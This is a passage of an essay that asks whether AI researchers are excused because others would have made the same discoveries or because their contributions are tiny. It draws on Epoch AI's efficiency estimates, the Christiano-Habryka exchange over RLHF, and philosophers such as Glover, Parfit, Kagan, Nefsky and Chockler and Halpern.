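The delay depends heavily on the rate of progress. Epoch AI's range runs from 1-fold to 50-fold a year, and at 1-fold, methods do not improve at all, so nothing would ever make up for a missing gain. The sixfold figure also leaves out growth in compute, which lets the field make up for a missing method sooner. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on Epoch AI's scale, and better methods alone would have supplied about 0.3 of that, so including compute growth roughly halves the delay.

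| Assumption about progress | A 1% gain is worth | A 7% gain is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows threefold a year | 3.3 days | 22.5 days |
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 2.0 days | 13.8 days |
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year, and compute grows too | 1.1 days | 7.5 days |
| Efficiency grows 50-fold a year | 0.9 days | 6.3 days |

All these figures assume that nobody else would ever have found the method. Suppose Team A publishes its 7 per cent gain on day 0, and Team B would have found the same method on day 90. That gap is plausible for leading companies, since Epoch AI put several of them within a few months of each other in late 2025. However, companies with equally good models may not have the same ideas.

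A milestone that the field reaches on day 60 would have come on day 74 without Team A. One that it reaches on day 85 would have come on day 90, when Team B's discovery would have let the field catch up. Milestones after day 90 come when they would have come anyway, so Team A has not hastened a catastrophe that becomes possible in two years. But if the harm builds up day by day, as with cyber-attacks, Team A has made attackers slightly more capable for 90 days.

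But Team A can't be sure that Team B would find the trick. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that somebody finds it within 90 days, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody ever does. The expected effect on a milestone two years away is then a fifth of two weeks, or nearly three days.

Knock-on effects can outlast the 90 days. A striking result attracts attention and money, other people start building on it, and Team B, which no longer needs to find the trick, works on something else. If this makes the whole field work just 1 per cent faster for one year, everything afterwards comes nearly four days sooner, including the milestone two years away. That gain would disappear only if Team B's discovery would have set off the same excitement three months later, and even then only after that excitement had ended. For a famous paper, the knock-on effects could easily be larger than the direct one.

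The calculation makes several assumptions that may fail:

- The gain multiplies everyone else's gains, whereas the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested partly overlapped.
- The gain is the same at every scale. Epoch AI assumed this for want of data, but the transformer's advantage grew with compute.
- Every developer adopts the method at once, and no later method makes it obsolete.
- Leaving knock-on effects aside, the rest of the field carries on at the same pace with or without it.
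- The harm depends only on when a capability arrives, and not on who has it first or how well the world has prepared.

### Paul Christiano's estimate of his own effect

Paul Christiano tried to make such an estimate for his own work. From 2017 to 2020 he worked at OpenAI on RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers people would rate highly. He saw it as a first step towards harder methods of making AI safe. It also made chatbots more useful, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, he defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

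In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent during his years there, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days, though he called these numbers wild guesses. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

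He had several reasons for a low figure. He argued that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that it was increasingly certain that somebody would do RLHF. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have caused less delay than it seemed, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up faster once they noticed, making up part of any delay.

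Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the claim that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI research. He argued that in the more than two years between OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other company working on capabilities had set up RLHF except Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have developed RLHF, or something just as good, without him. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to an argument against developing it. He wanted an example of an RLHF team that Christiano had not influenced.

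That is the right test, since a colleague who took up an idea because of you is part of your effect and cannot also be your replacement. The same requirement of independence makes the variational autoencoder a good case and the double helix a poor one.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about the size of the effect. Christiano called replaceability "a huge correction term" and preferred to ask how much investment had moved forward in time, and by how long. He thought people would soon have noticed how good the models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano readily accepted that figure. Christiano estimated that the delay would have been one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would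 go disproportionately into the most ambitious AI research and that the release had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both estimates are for the whole ChatGPT release, of which Christiano's work was one ingredient. Although the two had disagreed strongly at the start, their estimates overlapped in order of magnitude once both had to give a number of weeks.

Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that if others would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could have done no good either. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. His reply is sound, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. Habryka remembered people justifying work on RLHF by saying it was unlikely to happen without them. Anyone who makes that argument for the work's benefits can't then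 discount its harms on the grounds that someone else would have done it.

### When the replacement is a machine

In all these estimates the replacement is a person, who has to become interested, find funding and do the work, whereas an AI system could start the same day. *SEIS* (October 2026) describes AI agents that improve the software for running language models over a series of working sessions. One chain of agents completed a speculative decoder that made the model faster in its sixteenth session, and extended the decoder in its seventeenth. The agents relied on ideas that Leviathan's team and others had already published, and the paper claims no new guarantee for the algorithm. AI agents can now substitute for an engineer who could have built that decoder, but the result does not show that they could have replaced Leviathan.

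Much of the field's work is closer to the engineer's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes progress in algorithms as largely standard research and engineering, which AI may automate relatively early, speeding it up further. Automation and faster progress would each shrink the effect of one person's discovery. If an AI would have found the same trick three days later instead of 90, the head start affects only what the field achieves in those three days. And if efficiency doubled twice as often, growing 36-fold a year instead of sixfold, a lasting gain of 1 per cent would equal one day of progress instead of two.

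Machines also make many more attempts. If one attempt in thirty achieves a discovery, a company that makes a few hundred is nearly certain to achieve it. More attempts don't help if the system can't reach the idea at all, and in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, better feedback made one model succeed more often, but only on algorithms it could already recover. But a stronger model may reach ideas that a weaker one could not, so a researcher may stop being irreplaceable within months.

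The fact that an AI agent could have made a discovery does not show that anyone would have assigned it the problem. Agents need compute, and a company that puts them on one problem takes them off another, which may delay a different discovery. Someone also has to choose the problem and pay for the run. How much that person's decision mattered depends on whether another manager with a similar budget would have made the same one, however many agents were available.

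People who build AI researchers differ from the people those AI researchers replace, because their effect on timing can grow. A method that makes training 1 per cent more efficient brings every later capability forward by the same two days. A change that makes research itself permanently 1 per cent faster brings forward a capability one year away by nearly four days and one five years away by about 18. Rivals may copy the change or find it themselves, and the same limit then applies as with Team B. Until they do, the effect grows every day, so the usual guess of "a week or two" may be too low for anyone who works on automating AI research.

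## Whether a tiny contribution to a large harm can be wrong

A method that makes training 1 per cent more efficient brings later AI forward by about two days if nobody else would have found it. Many researchers contribute far less. One of them might be irreplaceable and still bring AI forward by only an hour over her whole career. She couldn't say that someone else would have done her work, but she could still say that an hour is too little to matter.

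### Harms too small to notice

Glover's examples of small contributions came from people who think that one more child hardly matters in an overpopulated world, or that a donation to famine relief is a drop in the ocean. The donor's reasoning is mistaken because a donation that would save someone's life is worth as much in a famine that kills a million people as in one that kills ten. Glover called this mistake a "size illusion", according to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on his essay. Researchers make the same mistake if they compare their own contribution with the whole of AI, because a thousandth of a catastrophe that kills a million people is still a thousand deaths.

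Some contributions are small by any standard, though. Glover's example is someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage, when everyone is supposed to be saving electricity. The heater might leave the whole community without power for a hundredth of a second longer. Every heater lengthens the power cut in this way, even if nobody can tell. An election, by contrast, has a sharp line between winning and losing, which Glover called an absolute threshold, so most votes don't change the result.

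To show that unnoticeable harms still count, Glover imagined a village where 100 unarmed people are having lunch. A hundred hungry bandits arrive with guns, and each takes one villager's meal. A week later they plan to do it again, but some of them now feel guilty, so one bandit suggests that each of them take a single bean from every bowl. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one. The bandits eat as much as before and the villagers go just as hungry, but every bandit can now say that he did no villager any noticeable harm.

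Glover concluded that we should divide such harms up instead of rounding them down to zero. If a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it. As the one exception, he was inclined to say that if only one person in the country ignores the appeal to save electricity, that person does no harm at all, because the effect never adds up to anything noticeable.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a darker version of the story. Each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on an instrument attached to his own victim. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit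 thought that each of these "harmless torturers" acts just as wrongly as he did before.

One explanation is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people, so he inflicts as much in total as when he had one victim. This assumes that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, which many people find hard to believe. Parfit defended the assumption with a case about thirst. A thousand wounded men lie in a desert, and a thousand helpers each have a pint of water to pour into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint.

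Suppose that an amount of water too small to notice can't relieve thirst. Then a man who gets 101 thousandths of a pint is no better off than with 100, and with 102 he is no better off than with 101. If we continue up to a full pint, a man who drinks all of it is as thirsty as one who drinks a tenth of it. To escape this conclusion, we must accept either that relief can be too small to notice, or that many steps can make someone much better off although no single step makes him better off. Parfit accepted the first. He argued that people make small mistakes when they describe their own experiences, so they could also be slightly wrong about how bad a pain is.

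Parfit's other explanation was that each torturer belongs to a group who together inflict great suffering, and in 1984 he recommended it as the less controversial of the two. He withdrew that recommendation in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), where he argued that we need to look only at the effects of single acts. Suppose that a torturer's innocent nephew visits on a holiday, when nobody else is at work, and his uncle lets him press the button. Lightning has already supplied the current that the other torturers usually would, so the effect is the same as on an ordinary day. Parfit thought that the nephew acts wrongly, because it makes no difference to the victims whether lightning or another torturer supplied the rest of the current. Many people disagree. If he is right, our researcher is as responsible for her hour of work when falling chip prices supply the rest of AI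 progress as when her colleagues do.

Such harms also occur outside thought experiments. *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) cites the Chernobyl explosion and the toxic leak at Bhopal in India. These disasters killed some people and made others ill, but they also affected many more people in ways that were supposedly slight, painless and imperceptible.

Each person's share of a harm depends on how the outcome with their act compares with the outcome without it, so the shares need not be equal. Parfit imagined that four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and that a fifth joins them instead of saving ten other people, who then die. An equal share would credit the fifth person with twenty lives, even though joining saved no one and left ten people to die. Equal shares are correct for the bandits only because we can assume that every bean matters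 as much as the next, which isn't true of AI methods whose gains overlap.

### One chance in *n* of a harm *n* times as large

Other harms increase in jumps, so most contributions have no effect and a few have a large one. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) uses the example of buying a chicken at a supermarket. The butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25, so most purchases don't trigger an order. A shopper might conclude that her purchase is almost certainly harmless.

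Suppose that the butcher orders *n* more chickens after every *n* sales, and call the harm involved in rearing and killing one chicken *h*.

1. If the day's sales come to an exact multiple of *n*, one sale fewer would have meant one crate fewer. On any other day, one sale fewer would have changed nothing.
2. A shopper who has no idea what the total will be has 1 chance in *n* that it is an exact multiple.
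3. If it is, her purchase adds a whole crate, with a harm of *n* × *h*.
4. The expected harm of her purchase is therefore (1/*n*) × (*n* × *h*) = *h*.

Because the crate size cancels out, a shopper who buys a chicken does as much expected harm as if the butcher killed one for each customer, whether he orders 25 at a time or 144. Kagan argues that the shopper shouldn't buy the chicken if its suffering outweighs her enjoyment of the meal.

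A purchase makes a difference only when the total number sold is an exact multiple of 25, and then every purchase does. If 67 people buy a chicken, even the 50th customer, whose purchase sets off the second order, makes no difference, because the next customer would otherwise have set off the same order a moment later. If exactly 75 people buy one, any of the 75 could have prevented the third crate by not buying.

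The result also depends on the shopper's ignorance. If someone proves to her that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day, she knows that her purchase will make no difference, and Kagan accepts that its expected harm is zero. He imagines a counter with a light that turns yellow after 24 sales. If a customer sees the yellow light and buys anyway, the expected harm of that purchase is 25 chickens.

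Parfit applied the same reasoning to much smaller chances. He assumed that one vote in a large swing state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were 200 million Americans when he wrote, so the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate was twice what that candidate's victory was worth to the average American. Spending an hour on voting would be worthwhile if the victory was worth more than half an hour to each of them.

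He also asked us to imagine nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with 100 components that have a one in a million chance per day of failing catastrophically. After 100 days, the engineers have run that risk a million times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 63 per cent, even though each engineer could truthfully have said that their own component was almost perfectly safe.

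### Harms without a sharp boundary

Kagan went on to claim that all collective harms of this kind involve triggers, even torture. Suppose a machine has a thousand switches, and the victim says he is in no pain when they are all off and in pain when they are all on. If the switches were turned on one by one and none changed how he felt, he would still say "no pain" at the end. So at least one switch must change how he feels. The change can be slight. He might report mild discomfort 11 times in 100 instead of 10. Kagan considered the objection that a different answer lets us infer only that the two states differ, not that the victim can perceive the difference. He replied that the victim is spontaneously reporting how he feels, so if the reports differ, the feelings differ.

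Julia Nefsky answered Kagan the same year in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. Kagan had described a village that depends on a small lake. If everyone takes one fish too many, the stock collapses, and he assumed that the loss of some particular fish triggers the collapse. In a passage that *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) quotes, Nefsky objects that there may be no sharp boundary between a stock that can replenish itself and one that can't. A heap of sand stops being a heap if you keep removing grains, but it is hard to believe that any one grain makes the difference. If the same is true of the fish, no villager has one chance in *n* of causing the collapse, and the calculation doesn't apply. *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with Nefsky and calls Kagan's approach untenable.

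*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, argues that people are too quick to see vagueness where harm comes in degrees. Each extra fish caught, for example, might make the stock slightly slower to recover. On his view, either many contributions do a little harm or a few do a lot, and the expected harm is much the same either way.

Allan Gibbard made a related point in 1971 about people who use too much gas when supplies are short, in a passage quoted in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018). The harm *n* such people do is the harm the first does, plus what the second adds, and so on up to the last. If the total is a disaster, these amounts can't all be zero.

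In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) fairly concludes that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that he was wrong. Gunnemyr then turns to theories of vagueness. Some philosophers think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, in which case some fish is the trigger after all. Others think "able to replenish itself" can be true to a degree, so each fish can lower the degree a little. Anyone who rejects both views still has to explain how the villagers can empty a healthy lake through steps that never make anything worse.

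### When the trigger is far away

Gibbard's sum implies that some contributions do harm, but a particular person can't use it to work out how likely their own contribution is to do harm. Mark Budolfson based his objection on this. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour burns the unsold shirts in a stove. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 for the next one.

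One purchase would add one shirt to the expected print run only if there were a 1 in 5,000 chance that Richard sells exactly 18,001. Budolfson argues that the real chance is far smaller, because sales have never come close. Even if we allow a 1 per cent chance that something bizarre has happened and sales could be anything up to 20,000, the chance of exactly 18,001 is about one in two million, and the purchase adds a 400th of a shirt.

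Budolfson thinks we know enough about how meat reaches the shops to say something similar about chickens. He is arguing against the theory that only consequences matter, and he doesn't conclude that people may buy whatever they like. He points out that factory farmers could make each purchase harmless, on this way of counting, by breeding and wasting many more animals, although their own conduct would then be even worse. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) reports that Nefsky uses Budolfson's argument in a later survey to cast doubt on appeals to very small chances.

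The T-shirt example refutes the idea that everyone's expected effect must equal the average, but only because no stock carries over from one month to the next. Budolfson specifies that the shirts are so thin that unsold ones fall apart within a month. If they lasted, each sale would leave Richard with one fewer shirt for the following month and bring the next print run closer, so the buffer would delay the effect of a purchase without removing it.

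### What an hour of AI progress can do

Most AI research resembles the heater more than the vote, since each lasting gain brings later capabilities forward a little for the whole world. Suppose AI-assisted fraud will cost £24 million a day from when it becomes possible until banks finish upgrading their defences on a fixed date. Research that brings the fraud forward by an hour then adds £1 million in losses. If the banks will only start upgrading once the fraud begins, the losses both start and end an hour earlier, so the research does almost no extra harm.

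Some decisions that turn a capability into a harm, such as whether to release a model, are all-or-nothing. Suppose a company reviews its newest model every 90 days and releases it if it has reached a certain standard. A researcher finds a method that helps the model reach that standard two days sooner. Usually this doesn't affect the release date. But there is a 2 in 90 chance that the model would otherwise have reached the standard within two days after a review, and then the method brings the release forward by 90 days. The expected change in the release date is 2/90 × 90 days, or two days, the same as if the company released models as soon as they were ready.

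A buffer can invalidate this calculation. If the model is already far above the standard and the company is waiting for a marketing campaign, the method won't change the release date. But a good method, unlike a paper T-shirt, lasts. It makes the released model slightly better, and the company can use it in the next model, which may be closer to the standard. Budolfson's objection is therefore weaker for lasting improvements in method than for work that is used in a single model and then discarded.

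Researchers inside a company may also know much more than Kagan's shopper about whether their work will make a difference. If a researcher knows a week before the review that a model is just short of the standard, the expected effect of her work that week may be far larger than average. If she knows that the company has cancelled the model, she can be confident that tuning it further will do very little.

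How much an average contribution matters depends on the size of the total harm and the number of people who share in it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people build advanced AI and that their work carries a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people. That is 80 million expected deaths, or 800 for each person if their effects add up. Even someone who contributes a thousandth of the average would account for 0.8 expected deaths. If the worst outcome were instead an accident that killed 1,000 people, with the same probability, the average would be one ten-thousandth of an expected death. For a harm of that size, "my part is too small to matter" may be reasonable, especially if the work also does some good.

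### Whether the expected effect is harmful at all

Glover's bandits and Parfit's torturers bring their victims no benefit, and Kagan assumes that chickens suffer more than people enjoy eating them. Nobody can assume that an advance in AI research does more harm than good, since the same advance may also make a medical treatment available sooner.

Suppose that a future model will enable terrorists to make a deadly virus, and that governments are building a network to detect new viruses early. The network will be ready on some unknown day in a 1,000-day period, and the model will arrive during the same period. If the model arrives first, a million people will die. A method that brings the model forward by two days then has a 2 in 1,000 chance of making it arrive before the network instead of after, which amounts to 2,000 expected deaths.

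But suppose the same method also brings forward a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a day. Two extra days of treatment save 2,000 people, and the expected effect is zero. If the virus would kill ten million, the method does great harm on balance. If the method also helps engineers finish the detection network two days sooner, the order of events stays the same, and only the benefit remains. None of this depends on how small the contribution is, because dividing all the numbers by a hundred would not change whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

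If a researcher can't tell whether her work does more good than harm, her uncertainty may be a good defence, but it would be equally good if her contribution were enormous. She may also be able to choose work whose balance of good and harm is clearer. If she brought the detection network forward by two days and did no work on the dangerous model, the same calculation would give 2,000 expected lives saved.

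## Responsibility for harm that would have happened anyway

A large contribution can change nothing if somebody else was ready to make it. A researcher in that position can admit that her work did serious harm and still rely on the excuse's moral premise, that people are responsible only for what their acts change.

Pre-emption shows what is wrong with the moral premise. Suppose Carl shoots Victor dead in a car park, and Dora, hiding behind the next car, would have shot him ten seconds later. The premise implies that Carl is responsible only for the loss of ten seconds of life, and that Dora, who never fired, is responsible for nothing. Neither would bear much responsibility, even though both came to kill Victor and he is dead.

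Without Dora, the same moral premise would hold Carl responsible for the whole death. Her willingness to commit the murder makes his crime trivial under the premise, even if he didn't know about her. Glover's hired killer could use the same defence. The premise implies that the more people are willing to do something terrible, the less responsible each of them is for doing it. Experiments can test how people judge replaceable agents, but a premise with this consequence needs at least an exception.

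We can't simply drop the moral premise, though, because it leads to good decisions in many cases. Suppose you can save either Jack's life or Kate's arm, and if you don't save Jack, somebody else certainly will. Parfit says you should save Kate's arm. You would normally get more credit for saving a life, but Jack will live whatever you do. Any replacement for the premise should imply that Carl acts wrongly, but not that you should save Jack.

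### Wrong as one of a set of acts

Parfit proposed in *Reasons and Persons* that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. If X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither makes him worse off. But he would have lived if neither had fired, so together they harm him, and each acts wrongly.

The principle needs a rule for choosing the set. The man would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore picked the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

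He tested this on two versions of a case, and it gives the right answer in both. X has poisoned a man, who will die in pain within minutes. In the first version, Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly. The man would have come to no harm if X had acted differently, so the smallest group is X alone and Y may go ahead. In the second version, Y was going to kill the man anyway, out of malice, so the smallest group is X and Y, and both act wrongly.

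The rule works less well when a group is larger than it needs to be. In Parfit's mine rescue, for example, five people did a job that needed only four. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away, so ten different pairs qualify as the smallest group, and none of them is the group of five who carried out the rescue.

The rule is harder to apply when a replacement is waiting. Carl can't be the smallest group by himself, because Victor would have died even without Carl's shot. The smallest group is Carl and Dora, which makes Dora one of the killers although she never fired. That may be acceptable, since she came with a gun. But a researcher's replacement may be a student who has never heard of the project and would have accepted the job if the company had offered it. Under the rule, either this student is one of the people who do the harm, or there is no such group and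 the researcher is not responsible.

Parfit also thought that what people know matters. In a variant of his story about thirsty men in the desert, the water cart is already full when you arrive with another pint. You have no moral reason to pour it in, because you know that there are enough helpers without you. Parfit stated this as a rule about benefits. Applied to harms, it implies that someone who knows that enough others are already doing the damage has no reason of this kind to stay out, which brings back the replacement claim.

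In the 1988 draft in which Parfit withdrew his appeal to groups, he argued that the two shooters together acted wrongly but that, judged by all the facts, neither did so individually. Blame was a separate question, and he thought it could depend only on what each man intended and had reason to believe:

- If neither knew about the other, each attempted murder, and it would not be unjust to punish both as much as successful murderers.
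- If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did wrong by making it likely that the other would.
- If there was no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot, as in a firing squad, we have to ask why they shot.

Parfit added that if there is any chance that enough others will hold back, each person should hold back too, as long as doing so requires no sacrifice. Holding back can't make things worse and may make them better.

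This seems to me the more useful of his two answers, though it doesn't address who caused what. It doesn't protect a researcher who knew of no rival at the time, even if historians find one later. It gives some protection to a researcher who means no harm and has excellent evidence that others are about to publish the same work. Other philosophers hold, on separate grounds, that knowingly taking part in a wrong makes a person responsible whatever the effects.

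### Responsibility without alternatives

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked the widely held principle that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. In his example, a man named Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell in advance what Jones will decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will make him do it, by threatening him, hypnotizing him or interfering with his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never has to step in.

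Jones could not have avoided the act, yet Frankfurt thought him exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black had no influence on what happened. The same reasoning applies if someone threatens Jones with a terrible penalty unless he does what he has already decided to do. The threat excuses him if he acts out of terror, but not if he acts on his earlier decision, even though he would have given in. Frankfurt proposed that people are not responsible for an act if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise.

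Some philosophers reject the example. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes one common reply, that Black must be watching for some sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment of hesitation. Jones could have given a different sign, so he did have an alternative, though a slight one. In *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, a philosopher who shares Frankfurt's general outlook on free will argues that people who find the story convincing have been misled by a bad argument.

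AI researchers can mostly ignore that dispute, because they can turn the job down, even if they can't prevent the outcome. Frankfurt was writing about responsibility for acts, so we can't use his argument to decide who is responsible for the outcome. But part of his reasoning still applies. A fact that had no influence on a person's decision is a poor excuse for that decision.

So we can ask a researcher whether she would have refused the job if she had believed that nobody else could do it. If she would have taken it anyway, for the salary and the interesting problems, the other applicants are like Black, and their availability doesn't excuse her. If she would have refused, her belief that she was replaceable did influence her, and Frankfurt's argument doesn't defeat her excuse. We would then have to ask whether she had good evidence for that belief.

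### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, who denied that every collective harm has a trigger, also rejects another assumption behind the excuse. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) argues that an act can do something towards an outcome even if it makes no difference to it. Her example is a voter who wants Hillary Clinton to beat Donald Trump. The voter probably doesn't expect her ballot to decide the result, but she thinks casting it makes some small progress towards a Clinton victory, and Nefsky agrees with her.

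Not every causal contribution counts as progress. According to Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, the account that Nefsky published in 2017 says that an act can help to bring about an outcome if two things are still possible at the time:

1. The outcome fails to occur, at least partly because too few people act in this way.
2. The outcome occurs, at least partly because enough people do.

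Asker illustrates the limits with passengers using buckets to bail out a ship that is taking on water. Whether or not they know it, pumps that cannot fail will start just before it is too late. If the passengers remove enough water in time, each bucketful is part of what keeps the ship afloat. But the ship was never going to sink, so on Nefsky's account none of the passengers helped to save it.

Whether a researcher helps to bring about a harm therefore depends on whether the harm is still avoidable. Suppose whether a dangerous model arrives before governments have prepared for it depends partly on how many skilled people work on it. Then each of them can help to make it arrive too early, even if no single resignation would change the date. If the model is certain to arrive too early, their work, like the buckets, does not help to bring that about. The account is a good answer to the small-contribution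 claim, but it is no answer to the inevitability claim if that claim is true.

It also excuses Carl if Dora was certain to shoot, so it can't be a complete account of responsibility. But real replacements are seldom as reliable as the pumps. Dora might have lost her nerve, and a rival laboratory might lose its funding.

Even where the account applies, it may not demand much. Nefsky wants a reason strong enough that a little extra pleasure or convenience doesn't outweigh it, and one that exists in the whole range of cases people worry about, from voting to climate change. Asker argues that helping can't provide a reason that meets both conditions. Nefsky thinks the resulting duty is loose. People who can help to limit climate change ought to avoid driving and flying enough of the time, but a particular Sunday drive need not be wrong. By analogy, a researcher might owe some restraint over a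 whole career without having to refuse any particular project. But a researcher could use that freedom to excuse every project in turn, and so never show any restraint.

### Two ways to put a number on responsibility

If responsibility doesn't stop where difference-making stops, perhaps it comes in degrees. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure:

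degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the outcome to depend on this person's act. Someone whose act was not part of the cause scores zero.

If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five votes would have to switch to make the result 6 to 5, at which point any voter still in the majority could reverse it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, each member of the majority is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. After a win by 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree is 1/501. If ten companies release the same dangerous method on the same day, each company's degree is 1/10, and it would shrink with each additional company but never reach zero.

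The measure gives a less definite score in cases of pre-emption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. Billy scores 0. Suzy scores 1 if we can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, because the bottle then survives without her throw. But that means imagining that Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws and misses. If we rule this out as unreasonable, we have to imagine that he doesn't throw, which is one change, and Suzy scores 1/2. Similarly, a researcher who publishes a week before a rival scores 1 or 1/2, depending on which imaginary cases we allow.

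Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. One man scores 1 for responsibility and the other nine score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If a researcher thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that one rival will release the same method on the same day, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody else will, her degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.6.

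These scores are not shares of a total. The six winners of a 6 to 5 vote have six units of responsibility between them. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does divide a total. Imagine that people join a project one at a time, and write down how much each adds on arrival. Then repeat this for every possible order and take the average:

share of person i = average over all orders of [v(P and i) − v(P)]

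P is the set of people who arrived before i, and v is the value of what a group can achieve. Suppose two researchers could each make a discovery alone. Whoever arrives first adds the whole discovery, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit, even though the other would have made the discovery anyway.

Now suppose that Ines has an indispensable idea and that either Jon or Kim can write the program for it. The three can join in six orders. In the four where Ines isn't first, the project succeeds when she joins. In the other two, it succeeds when Jon or Kim joins second. Ines gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/6 each. Jon's share is small but not zero, even though Kim could fully replace him.

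The two measures often disagree:

| Case | If one of them had stayed out | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people make a discovery that either could make alone | Nothing changes | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Two people make a discovery that needs both | No discovery | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Eleven people vote yes when six are needed | Nothing changes | 1/6 each | 1/11 each |
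| Six people vote yes when six are needed | The motion fails | 1 each | 1/6 each |

The Shapley value can't distinguish the first two cases, although in one of them either person could have prevented the discovery. The degree of responsibility has the opposite weakness, since it gives each voter on the winning side a score of 1 whether the vote was 1 to 0 or 100 to 99. Chockler and Halpern report that this had led Halpern to start work on a measure based on the Shapley value.

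The Shapley value also doesn't determine who should be counted among those sharing the blame. It depends on what people *could* do, so if we include a rival who could have made the discovery but spent the year on something else, she gets half the blame. If we leave her out, the discoverer gets all of it. Parfit had the same problem with his smallest group.

Shares are also a bad guide to what to do. In another of Parfit's cases, four people are all needed to save a hundred lives, and one of them could save fifty other people alone. Her Shapley value in the joint rescue is 25 lives, so if she goes by shares, she will save the fifty and the hundred will die. She should count the full hundred as the effect of joining, and so should each of the others. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes the same point about two people who can save two lives only by acting together,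 and who should each think of themselves as saving two.

Neither measure includes what people intended or what else they could have done. Chockler and Halpern say President Truman was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to judge whether he acted wrongly we would have to consider his alternatives. Their basic measure also does not depend on how much each person contributed. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps the 100 pounds that make it collapse, both get the same score. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a person with one vote can score 1/2 even when someone else controls a thousand, because the one vote would be decisive if the other person split the thousand evenly.

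Courts may not want to divide responsibility into fractions. If Suzy and Billy break a $100 bottle together and Billy has no money, an American court can make Suzy pay the full $100.

### A soldier whose victims would have died anyway

In July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica in Bosnia, soldiers shot about 1,200 Muslim civilians, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covers conflicts. In his guilty plea, one of the soldiers, Dražen Erdemović, recalled killing about 70 people, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*. He said he took part only because he would otherwise have been killed himself. If he had refused, the rest of the squad would still have shot the prisoners.

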